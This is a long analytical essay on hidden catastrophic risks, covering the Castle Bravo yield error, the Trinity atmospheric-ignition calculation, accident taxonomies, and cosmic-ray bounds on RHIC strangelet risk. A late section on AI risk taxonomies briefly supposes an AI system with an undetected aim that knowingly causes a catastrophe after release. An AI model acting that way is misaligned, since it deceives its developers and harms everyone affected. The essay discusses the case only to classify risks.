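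The fallout caused the worst radiological disaster in American history. The unexpected yield was partly responsible, but the organizers had also misjudged the weather, gone ahead after the winds became less favourable, and not evacuated the nearby islands as a precaution. The cloud drifted east over three inhabited atolls and Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. The Americans evacuated the servicemen the next day, but did not begin to evacuate 154 Marshall Islanders who were about 185 kilometres from the explosion until the morning of 3 March.

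Radiation staff estimated that people received whole-body doses of 175 rad on Rongelap, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik. Without treatment, about 400 rad kills roughly half of those who receive it. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and exposed its 23 crewmen to about 300 roentgens, a closely related unit. One of them later died, apparently from complications, and the incident caused a diplomatic crisis with Japan. The test's own firing crew had to shelter in the most heavily shielded room of their bunker for 11 hours.

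Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the area of the fallout at 7,000 square miles, about 18,000 square kilometres. It adds that the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

The usual explanation for the mistake is that the designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Natural lithium has two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Lithium-7 made up about 60 per cent of the lithium in the Bravo bomb, and the designers supposedly expected it to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from fusion can break up lithium-7 and produce tritium too, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than they had calculated. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives this account, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes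 the error to the fuel, and Ord and colleagues use the lithium-7 story as their main example of a model that failed.

Two Los Alamos scientists now say this explanation is false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 contributed only slightly to Bravo's yield, according to modern computer calculations. They asked colleagues at the rival Livermore laboratory to check, who got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have used poor equations of state, the rules for how a material's pressure changes with its density and temperature. They add that the real reason may never be fully understood, because few documents from the time explain it.

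Bravo's designers understood lithium-7 poorly, but according to Bates and Chadwick this accounts for little of the error. Their article gives no yield figures from the new calculations, so outsiders cannot check the result in detail. The older explanation was easy to believe. On the day of the Bravo test, a physics journal published one of the first measurements of tritium production from lithium-7, and the value was about a seventh of the modern one, although it covered only part of the reaction. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate more than sixfold.

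The other tests in the series give outsiders some evidence. The table uses Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures for the five tested devices that had a prediction before the series began.

| Test | Predicted yield (megatons) | Predicted range | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | 4–8 | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 1.5–7 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.33–2.5 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 | 1–6 | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1–2.5 | 1.69 |

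Romeo used natural lithium, more than 92 per cent of it lithium-7, and exceeded its predicted yield by the largest factor, which fits the traditional explanation. But Union's lithium was 95 per cent lithium-6, and its yield was still at least 73 per cent above the prediction. Lithium-7 can hardly explain that, so some other error probably also affected the calculations.

Only Nectar's yield fell within the original range. The designers had therefore been overconfident about the whole series, including Koon, which produced about a tenth of the expected energy. Koon reportedly failed because neutrons from its fission stage heated the fusion fuel too early, so it compressed poorly. If so, Koon is a better example than Bravo of an omitted mechanism.

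### Could Trinity have gone wrong in the same way?

Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about atmospheric ignition. He imagines a history called "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, the physicists overlooked this as easily as their successors overlooked lithium-7, and life on Earth ended in 1945.

The comparison omits that the Bravo calculation was a best estimate, while LA-602 was a conservative bound. The Bravo designers wanted to know how large the explosion would be, so their estimate could be too low or too high. An ordinary error in that calculation led directly to a wrong yield prediction, whereas an error in LA-602 would have had to exceed the deliberate exaggeration and the safety factor combined to change the conclusion.

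Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, but an error of that size would not have made the Trinity test dangerous. If the true energy gain in hot air had been 2.5 times the value in LA-602, the safety factor at a temperature of 3 MeV would have fallen from 60 to 24, which is still safe. The lowest safety factor, 1.6 at about 10 MeV, would have fallen to 0.64, and air at that temperature could have ignited. But Trinity released about two million times too little energy to heat a large enough region to that temperature.

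An omitted mechanism would have been more worrying, and on the traditional account of Bravo, the designers missed one. They could have exaggerated every number for lithium-6 and still left out lithium-7. Similarly, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated only the reactions they had thought of. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that conservative estimates do not protect against a mistaken theory or model.

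The physicists had some protection against overlooking a dangerous reaction. Air contains only a few elements in any quantity, and the masses of their nuclei limit the energy that any rearrangement of them can release. Even a complete merger of two nitrogen nuclei releases only about 50% more energy than LA-602 assumed, so an overlooked reaction between them could not have released vastly more. The greater danger would have been a reaction that spread by some means other than heat, as fission does through neutrons. LA-602 had only limited measurements to rule this out.

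If Bates and Chadwick are right, Bravo provides weaker support for Bostrom's particular analogy. A poor equation of state would be more like an unmeasured quantity, which a conservative bound can guard against when physicists know which direction of error is dangerous. Bostrom's broader warning is unaffected, because the experts were still wrong by a factor of 2.5. It may even be stronger, since for decades many people, including some inside Los Alamos, accepted an explanation of the error that was probably wrong.

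### Teller's "longer extrapolations"

Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on "longer extrapolations". He may have exaggerated, but the remark is plausible, and it is one of the few judgements from the time about the strength of the evidence.

The obvious new facts were the explosions at Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Teller probably did not have the reaction rate of nitrogen in mind, since it was still unknown. Until Trinity, the physicists had never observed a nuclear fireball and had to predict the conditions inside one from theory and laboratory experiments. Some of Teller's confidence in October may therefore have come from knowing that the atmosphere had not ignited, which nobody could have used as evidence before the test.

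A long extrapolation to the bomb's temperature would not have been very dangerous, because the margin for error was large. A fission bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million degrees. Even if the physicists had underestimated this temperature a hundredfold, the thermal energy would still have been less than a hundredth of the 8.5 MeV barrier between nitrogen nuclei, and fusion would have been far too rare to sustain itself. This part of the argument relied on the repulsion between electric charges, which physicists had tested thoroughly, so they had good reason to trust their answer for a bomb like Trinity.

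The physicists had less reason to trust the broader claim that air could not ignite at any temperature. That claim depended on the reaction rate of nitrogen at energies where nobody had measured it, and on a complete list of the ways a reaction could spread. The 2-barn bound dealt with the first problem. For the second, they could rely only on how hard they had looked, and even in 1946 Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not claim to have ruled out every other mode of burning.

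## Is this an accident, or a separate class of risk?

Suppose that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overlooked some mode of burning and the Trinity test had ignited the air. Most people would call that an accident, because nobody wanted it to happen. Bostrom, who calls this scenario Castle Bravissimo, puts such dangers in a class of their own. The label matters because people handle accidents by testing a device before they rely on it and, if it fails, finding out why and changing the design, and after Castle Bravissimo nobody would have been left to do that.

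### The case for calling it an accident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe what was then the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use a system unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They add a structural perspective, for harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. On one view, railways that ran as intended helped cause the First World War in this way, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

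Castle Bravissimo is an accident by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because a more careful physicist could have prevented it by noticing the danger. A more patient, competent or cautious engineer could greatly reduce the risk of an accident, whereas a structural risk stays about the same even if one person behaves differently. Castle Bravissimo does resemble a structural risk in that the bomb, like the trains, would have worked. It involves no misuse in the sense above, since nobody on the project meant to harm the planet.

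Their definition of an accident fits this case less well, because a bomb that ignites the atmosphere has worked as designed. Whether "the system" behaved as intended depends on whether the system includes the air around the bomb. Including the air makes more sense, since the physicists wanted an explosion only in New Mexico.

People also disagree about whether the word "accident" excuses anyone. One commenter on David Krueger's LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* took him to mean that negligence could well cause a catastrophe nobody intended, and placed such cases between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the word tends to imply blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

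On that usage, Castle Bravissimo would be an accident whether or not the physicists had been careless. This is useful, because it is hard to say how careless they would have been. Bostrom's Type-0 category assumes only ordinary scrutiny, and the first atomic bomb arguably called for more.

### Accidents that follow from a reasonable belief

Sociologists have a more precise vocabulary for accidents, which *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) reviews and extends. In the 1970s Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that people had ignored warnings before each one. He called these disasters "failures of foresight", which implies that a better organization could, in principle, have prevented them.

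Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents give no useful warning. In a system with millions of parts, small faults happen all the time, and occasionally several coincide in a way nobody could have predicted. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it was inevitable, even if rare. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that supplied cooling water, the backup valves happened to be shut, a hanging tag hid the light that would have revealed this, and a relief valve stuck while its indicator gave a false reading.

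Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning one event triggers the next before anyone can intervene. A fusion reaction spreading through the air would have been tightly coupled. But in Castle Bravissimo, every part of the bomb works, and the disaster follows from one false belief about the air rather than a coincidence of small faults.

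Downer proposes the term "epistemic accident" for cases like this. Such an accident happens because a technological assumption turns out to be wrong, although engineers had good reasons to accept it beforehand. In his main example, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the metal skin so that any tear would stop within 40 inches. It had also pressurized and depressurized a test section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

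But the test section was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft had spent 19 years in salty air, and water had got into gaps in its glued joints. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches.

Boeing's engineers had left out conditions that they did not know were important, and Downer thinks every test has this weakness. Testers can control only a limited number of the endless conditions that might matter. If engineers base both the design and the test on the same false belief, the test will not expose it. But the official investigation also blamed the airline's maintenance, so even this example may include some ordinary negligence.

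Castle Bravissimo fits the definition of an epistemic accident well. Downer expects such accidents mostly in highly innovative systems, where experience has not yet exposed false assumptions, and Bostrom expects Type-0 risks in similar systems.

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) applies the idea to a possible global catastrophe. In the 1990s a German company altered a common bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol and leave a sludge usable as fertilizer. When researchers in Oregon mixed the sludge, which contained live bacteria, into soil where wheat was growing, the wheat died within two weeks. The first official safety tests had used sterile soil, so they could not have shown how the bacterium interacted with other soil organisms. The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, told a New Zealand commission in 2001 that field trials might have let the bacterium spread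 around the world and destroy crops.

Other scientists attacked her testimony. She withdrew a claim that regulators had formally approved the trials, and acknowledged that her fears of a worldwide famine went beyond what she had observed, which was dead wheat in soil samples. Downer nevertheless finds it plausible that regulators could have caused a catastrophe while following all the proper procedures, and hard to say who would have been at fault. If he is right, sociologists already have a category that covers disasters on the scale of Castle Bravissimo.

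### What ordinary accidents leave behind

A working device and the absence of negligence are not enough to distinguish Castle Bravissimo from an epistemic accident, although the argument for a separate class often begins with them. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster was at least partly an epistemic accident, and the flood defences there performed as designed. The designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami, and the regulators' models relied on the same mistaken assumption about earthquakes.

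A better reason to treat atmospheric ignition as a separate class is that nobody could learn from it. Downer expects that a normal accident will never happen the same way twice, because it depends on an unlikely coincidence. An epistemic accident will probably happen again until somebody corrects the belief that caused it, and engineers can learn from the accident what to correct. Investigators could not explain why a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea in 1954 until a second Comet crashed a few months later. They then recovered the wreckage and discovered that the square windows concentrated stress at their corners, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

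Modern aircraft are safe largely because engineers have had many such lessons. The head of the American aviation regulator told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a fifty-to-seventy-year process. Castle Bravissimo would have taught us just as much about nitrogen, but nobody would have survived to use the information.

Statistics would not help either, because a danger that can appear only once leaves no earlier failures to count, whereas an airline can estimate its risks from millions of flights. Natural events sometimes provide the missing evidence, as cosmic rays did for the particle accelerator. Nielsen explains why such evidence can mislead when people design something deliberately. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Ice-nine could be possible even though it has never formed by chance. Water molecules can be arranged in so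 many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them, but someone who understood water well enough could produce the dangerous arrangement directly.

These arguments concern the consequences of a disaster, whereas Downer classifies accidents by their causes, so both sides can be right. Judged by its cause, Castle Bravissimo would have been an epistemic accident, but engineers could not have managed it as they manage other epistemic accidents. This difference is partly a matter of degree. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessments of nuclear reactors and other technologies that could fail catastrophically. A reactor disaster would do terrible harm, but it would leave survivors who could study it.

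### Bad luck or failed coordination?

Bostrom uses a different test for Type-0. He does not think lack of intent is enough to qualify, because people can knowingly take a risk without wanting the outcome. In a variation on Castle Bravissimo, careful calculations show a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and the oceans, and settling the question would take another ten years of study. The 1 per cent reflects the limits of the physicists' knowledge, since the air either can ignite or cannot.

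The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait the ten years. (Bostrom asks in a note why it should not then wait permanently.) But the leaders would also have feared that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have tested the bomb to make it less likely that Germany alone would have one. If the air had then ignited, the rivalry would have been as much a cause as the physics.

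Bostrom therefore says that this version fits Type-2a, except that the powerful actors have an incentive to risk devastation rather than to cause it outright. Most of the people exposed to that risk have no say in it. To keep such cases out of Type-0, he counts a disaster as "inadvertent" only if it comes from bad luck rather than failed coordination.

The original Castle Bravissimo scenario, in which nobody notices the danger, only partly passes this test. Physicists who have never thought of ignition have no reason to delay because of it. But without the war, nobody would have built an atomic bomb in such a hurry, and a well-coordinated world might not have built one at all. Bostrom concedes that the case is ambiguous.

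Fear of a German bomb also explains the beginning of the project better than the end. It was Compton and Oppenheimer's reason for continuing in 1942, but the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. A known 1 per cent risk would still have made the July test a Type-2a case, because the war with Japan gave the leaders a strong incentive to go ahead. But they could no longer have argued that Hitler would otherwise take the same risk first.

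Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a real accident with similar causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

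The 1 per cent case is less clearly structural than the Manhattan Project's leaders would have thought. A risk is structural if one side's restraint would hardly reduce it. The leaders believed they were in a race with Germany, which would have given them an incentive to accept the risk, but they were mistaken. The German physicists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, so American restraint would have removed most of the wartime danger.

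Bostrom concedes in a note that coordination problems may play a part even in the strangelet scenario, his purer example of Type-0. The officials who fund physics may care more about satisfying curiosity and less about safety or practical benefits than the public whose money they spend. Nations also compete for scientific prestige. With better coordination, the world might have built fewer accelerators. Most large technologies involve some conflict of this sort, so real cases will probably only approximate Type-0.

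### How a danger changes type

Type-0 also shades into Type-1, in which a few of the people who have access to a technology use it to destroy civilization. If each user has a chance p of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one of N users does so is:

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If p is one in a million, about 3 million people would need access before the chance of disaster reached 95 per cent. In a clear Type-0 case, ordinary use causes the disaster, so p is 1 and the first user causes it. This is one way to understand why Bostrom calls Type-0 the limiting case of Type-1.

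The formula is the same for both types, but the remedies differ. The police can reduce a Type-1 danger by watching for people with murderous plans, but they cannot pick out a well-meaning scientist who is doing what everybody else considers safe.

A world government would not handle a Type-0 danger much better. Bostrom defines the other three types by what happens under the world's present weak institutions, but he leaves that condition out of his definition of Type-0. Stronger institutions could help indirectly by giving people time for a longer investigation, but otherwise a perfectly coordinated world would make the same mistake. Of the four ways he lists to protect a vulnerable world, only restricting technology would act directly on a Type-0 danger, and he considers a general restriction "exceedingly unpromising".

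The type of a danger can also change as people learn about it. Suppose the air really could ignite. While nobody suspects this, the bomb is a Type-0 vulnerability. If physicists find a 1 per cent chance of ignition and their governments are at war, the vulnerability becomes Type-2a. Once everybody knows that an explosion would certainly ignite the air, only somebody willing to end the world would set one off. The danger is then Type-1 if such people can get a bomb.

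Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, went through a change of this kind. People used them for decades without knowing that they destroyed the ozone layer. Once chemists discovered this, the problem resembled Type-2b, because many users were each doing a little damage, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals out under the Montreal Protocol. Bostrom, who mentions CFCs in a note, adds that they are also powerful greenhouse gases, and imagines a world where industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was delayed but dramatic. The real damage was slow enough for people to discover it and respond, which would have been impossible if the atmosphere had ignited.

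### Was the danger ever hidden?

Trinity is an obviously flawed example of an unforeseen catastrophe because Teller foresaw the danger. The real history is a success for ordinary scientific caution, so Bostrom has to alter it to obtain a Type-0 case. He supposes that the physicists could easily have overlooked ignition, but this seems doubtful because the knowledge Teller needed for the Super directly suggested the danger.

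The people on Nielsen's magnesium planet would have no such clue, because they have never seen a fire. Nielsen also quotes Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, so it did not help him judge a nuclear bomb.

Strangelets are also a poor example of an unforeseen danger, since physicists discussed them before RHIC started. Nobody can name a current unforeseen danger, because anyone who names one has foreseen it. Examples must come from past surprises, such as Castle Bravo.

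| | Trinity (ignition) | Castle Bravo (excess yield) | RHIC (strangelets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anybody name the hazard beforehand? | Yes, Teller in 1942 | No, the predicted range stopped at 8 megatons | Yes, before the collider started |
| Main kind of ignorance | Unmeasured quantity: how readily nitrogen nuclei react | Disputed: an omitted mechanism (lithium-7) or poor equations of state | Possible unknown law: whether strange matter is stable, and with what charge |
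| Incentive to proceed | The war, and at first the fear of a German bomb | The arms race with the Soviet Union | Scientific curiosity and national prestige |
| Chance to learn from failure | None, if the whole atmosphere had ignited | Yes, at the expense of the people under the fallout | None, if the planet had turned into strange matter |

Castle Bravo is the only one of the three cases that surprised the people responsible, and it is also the only one that could not have ended civilization. History cannot include an unforeseen disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The absence of such cases is therefore very little evidence of how common these dangers are.

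Trinity is also a poor model because the physicists already understood most of the relevant physics. The main gap was the reaction rate of nitrogen, and they could put an upper limit on that. They would have had no way to do this for the effects of an undiscovered law. Anybody who takes Trinity as typical will probably overestimate how well scientists can handle risks that depend on unknown physics.

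Still, people can know the laws of physics and miss a danger. Nielsen used to assume that physical law and the existing level of technology determined whether a simple recipe for catastrophe could exist, but he later decided that other factors matter too. For example, whether a molecule can cause a pandemic also depends on the immune systems it encounters, which are partly an accident of history. Scientists living beside Weaver and Wood's imaginary ocean could likewise have had a complete theory of fusion and still missed the danger because they had not measured how much deuterium was in the water.

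### Where AI taxonomies put such cases

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to the severe risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work. They describe four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
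- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

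An AI version of Castle Bravissimo could be a mistake in this sense, because an AI system might run an experiment with a danger that neither the system nor its operators knew about. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper. They argue that testing and other standard safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They acknowledge that such harm is so unlikely partly because the bar for "severe" is very high.

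That argument is reasonable for power grids but weak for Type-0 dangers, because any surviving civilization will have a record without a fatal mistake, and a test protects people only if they can survive its failure. Shah and colleagues also recommend releasing a system in stages, which helps if small failures come before large ones, and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, which operators can do only if they recognize those situations. Two other suggestions, making the AI more capable and using "shields" that check whether its actions are safe, could do more, because a better system or checker might notice a hazard that people had missed.

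Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knows, whereas Bostrom separates his types by what people know and what they have reason to do. The same event can therefore be classified differently in the two schemes. Suppose a developer releases a system after ordinary checks, and the system has an undetected aim and knowingly causes a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment. It would also be a Type-0 case if catastrophe was the default outcome and the developer would have released the system even without competitors. If the developer knew of the risk but released the system anyway to stay ahead of a rival, it would be closer to Type-2a.

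Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything, and that they chose them to group risks with similar remedies. By that standard, there is a good case for putting dangers that are both hidden and unsurvivable in a separate area, because the usual cycle of testing, failure and correction cannot deal with them.

The paper addresses unforeseen dangers in its assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues write that if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They expect no such jump as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually, so they plan to find their mistakes by testing each generation of systems before the next. The Manhattan Project's physicists had to rely on calculation because no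 series of slightly hotter explosions led up to Trinity.

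## Who may accept a small chance of destroying everything?

No smaller explosion could show before Trinity whether the atmosphere would ignite, so somebody had to decide that the calculation was good enough. As far as surviving accounts show, a few physicists and scientific administrators decided this among themselves. Everyone else on Earth shared the risk, including people in enemy and neutral countries, and nobody consulted them.

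### The rule in 1945

Compton and Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 to continue while the physicists worked out the size of the danger. No well-known account describes a later meeting where anyone weighed the risk again. The only explicit rule is the three-in-a-million threshold that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, but he takes the threshold seriously. As far as he knows, Compton never corrected Buck, although he had every reason to if she had wrongly shown him gambling with the future of humanity. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and regarded an actual risk of three in a million as about the most he could accept. Readers in 1959 do not seem to have objected, since no controversy followed.

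When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe addressed the size of the danger but did not say whether Compton would really have gone ahead at three in a million.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million corresponds to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The war was killing more than 25,000 people a day on average. Someone who counted only the living could argue that the bomb would justify the risk if it shortened the war by a few hours. This argument leaves out later generations, and it lets American physicists risk the lives of people in neutral countries for an Allied victory. It is also hard to reconcile with Compton's other remark to Buck, that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending human life.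 That remark seems to rule out any threshold above zero.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in chapter 17 of *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no evidence the scientists told America's civilian leaders about the danger. This needs some qualification, because James Conant was a civilian member of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb in 1945, and his notes on Trinity show that he had heard people discuss ignition. Teller's reassuring letter to Fermi also ended up in the files of the committee's scientific panel. But Teller wrote it after the test, and neither document shows that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, or President Truman knew of the question beforehand.

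The lack of any record in the archives is only moderate evidence that civilian leaders were not told of the risk, because people may have raised it in person, as Oppenheimer did with Compton. If Ellsberg is right that they were not told, wartime secrecy does not excuse the omission. Secrecy explains why nobody could ask the public, but it was no reason to keep the risk from Stimson, who already knew about the bomb.

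Ellsberg contrasts this with Germany, where, according to Speer, Hitler learned of a similar fear and disliked the idea. If so, a dictator heard about the danger while an elected government may not have. But the contrast depends entirely on Speer's memoir, and Hitler's displeasure doesn't show that he made any decision because of the danger.

The question was no secret inside Los Alamos. Sam Cohen, who later designed the neutron bomb, recalled a well-attended talk on the Super where someone asked Teller whether the bomb would burn up the atmosphere. Teller replied that they were safe by about a factor of ten. When asked how accurate his nuclear data were, he smiled and said they might be off by a factor of ten. Cohen clearly enjoyed telling this story decades later, but it suggests that the people in the room knew about the uncertainty and had no part in deciding what to do about it.

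After checking the arithmetic for the ignition calculation, Hamming told his colleague that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody had done experiments at the necessary energies. The colleague replied that he had wanted only the arithmetic checked. A friend then found Hamming pacing the corridor and told him not to worry, because "no one will ever blame you". The friend was right, which makes such decisions unusual. Fear of blame normally restrains people who risk other people's lives, but if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to blame them.

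### Bridgman's objection

Percy Bridgman argued against taking such a risk in his letter to Bethe before the underwater bomb test of 1946. Bridgman was an expert on matter at high pressure and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory", and that to an outsider, the reasoning that would justify even the slightest risk of so large a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

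The first point is hard to rebut but also hard to apply, because it counts against every experiment in new conditions, including thousands that proved harmless, and gives no way to tell which to stop. Teller's worry about nitrogen was more useful because it concerned a specific reaction that somebody could calculate.

Bridgman seems to have been less afraid of destroying the world than of how people would react if they learned how casually scientists had treated the possibility. He warned that if the public learned that the case for safety was flimsy, it might turn against science in general and suppress "all scientific freedom". This was a reason to develop a better argument and make it public. Bethe's public article on whether air or water could explode appeared the same week that an official forwarded the letter to General Groves, though nobody has shown that the letter prompted it. The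 United States exploded the underwater bomb on 25 July, three weeks before the date on LA-602.

### A danger the public heard about first

In 1999 people outside physics learned of a possible catastrophe at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider before the experiment began. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts that a London newspaper headed its story on the collider "The final experiment?" and that its reporter described the machine's first beam as a "test-firing". *The Black Hole Case* adds that the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report before the end of the month. They finished by the end of September.

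Jaffe and colleagues examined three dangers. They quickly dismissed black holes because, even under generous assumptions about how small a volume could hold all the energy of a collision, its gravity would be only about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one. The second danger was that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent collision could tip it into a different one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays have collided at comparable energies about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, without triggering such a change. From this they calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over the collider's lifetime, even after allowing for the rarity of nuclei as heavy as gold among cosmic rays.

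Strangelets needed more careful analysis. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, describes how a strangelet's runaway growth would continue after it absorbed its first few nuclei. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink through rock to the centre of the Earth. At five times that mass, it would be larger than an atom, and gravity and the random motion of the surrounding matter could bring it more matter whatever its charge. The Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius, and the energy released might resemble that of a supernova.

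The growth could stop on its own, for example if the strangelet reached a stable form with a positive charge or if the energy from absorbing a nucleus broke it apart. Jaffe and colleagues did not know enough about strange matter to establish that either would happen, so they didn't count them in favour of safety.

### What the Moon and stars can prove

The strongest public reassurance was that nature had already done the experiment, because cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon.

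A cosmic ray that reaches the Moon hits a stationary nucleus, so a strangelet made in the middle of the collision would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up against other nuclei in the lunar soil. RHIC's two beams meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet made in the same way could be almost at rest and survive. If collisions produce only strangelets of this kind, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

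Jaffe and colleagues considered that assumption unrealistic but made some allowance for break-up. Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. They assumed strangelets were a million times less likely to survive there than at RHIC, which leaves the equivalent of 10²² RHIC collisions. Since none of these destroyed the Moon, the chance of disaster per collision should be below about 1 in 10²². For the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC, this limits the total chance to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

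Dar, De Rujula and Heinz avoided the gap by considering cosmic rays that happen to meet head-on in space. Let p be the chance that one RHIC-like collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet:

1. Over ten billion years, these encounters would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
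3. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, strangelets would then destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year.
4. Each destruction would look something like a supernova. A galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again. So p must be below about 10⁻¹⁹.
5. For all of RHIC's planned collisions together, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

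This argument has gaps too. A strangelet might live long enough to start consuming the laboratory but decay during the millions of years before a star forms. Kent (2000), deliberately playing devil's advocate, found other gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. For instance, strangelets drifting through space would meet mostly hydrogen and might turn into something harmless that would not form in metal or rock. The calculation also assumes that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The limit depends on the cube of that speed, so if the true speed were a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit would rise a thousandfold, to one in 50,000.

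Kent also pointed out that the Moon argument could fail without any unusual assumption about how fast strangelets move. It would fail if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei produced them, because the Moon has too little gold or lead to provide a useful limit.

The table gives the published limits for the collider's planned ten years. The last column shows each limit multiplied by the world population at the time, about six billion.

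| Evidence | Assumption about dangerous strangelets | Upper limit on the risk | Average deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron collisions can make them, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon | They need a nucleus about as heavy as gold, but only lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron is enough, but they need RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon | They need a nucleus about as heavy as gold, and RHIC's energies | 1 (no limit) | 6 billion |
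| Supernovae | They destroy the Earth quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae | They destroy it over as long as a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

### Is one in 50 million small?

Dar, De Rujula and Heinz called their limit on the risk "safe and stringent" and wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent replied that the claim about 500 million years was wrong. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the average number of disasters over that time would be one, which means a 63 per cent chance that RHIC would have destroyed the Earth.

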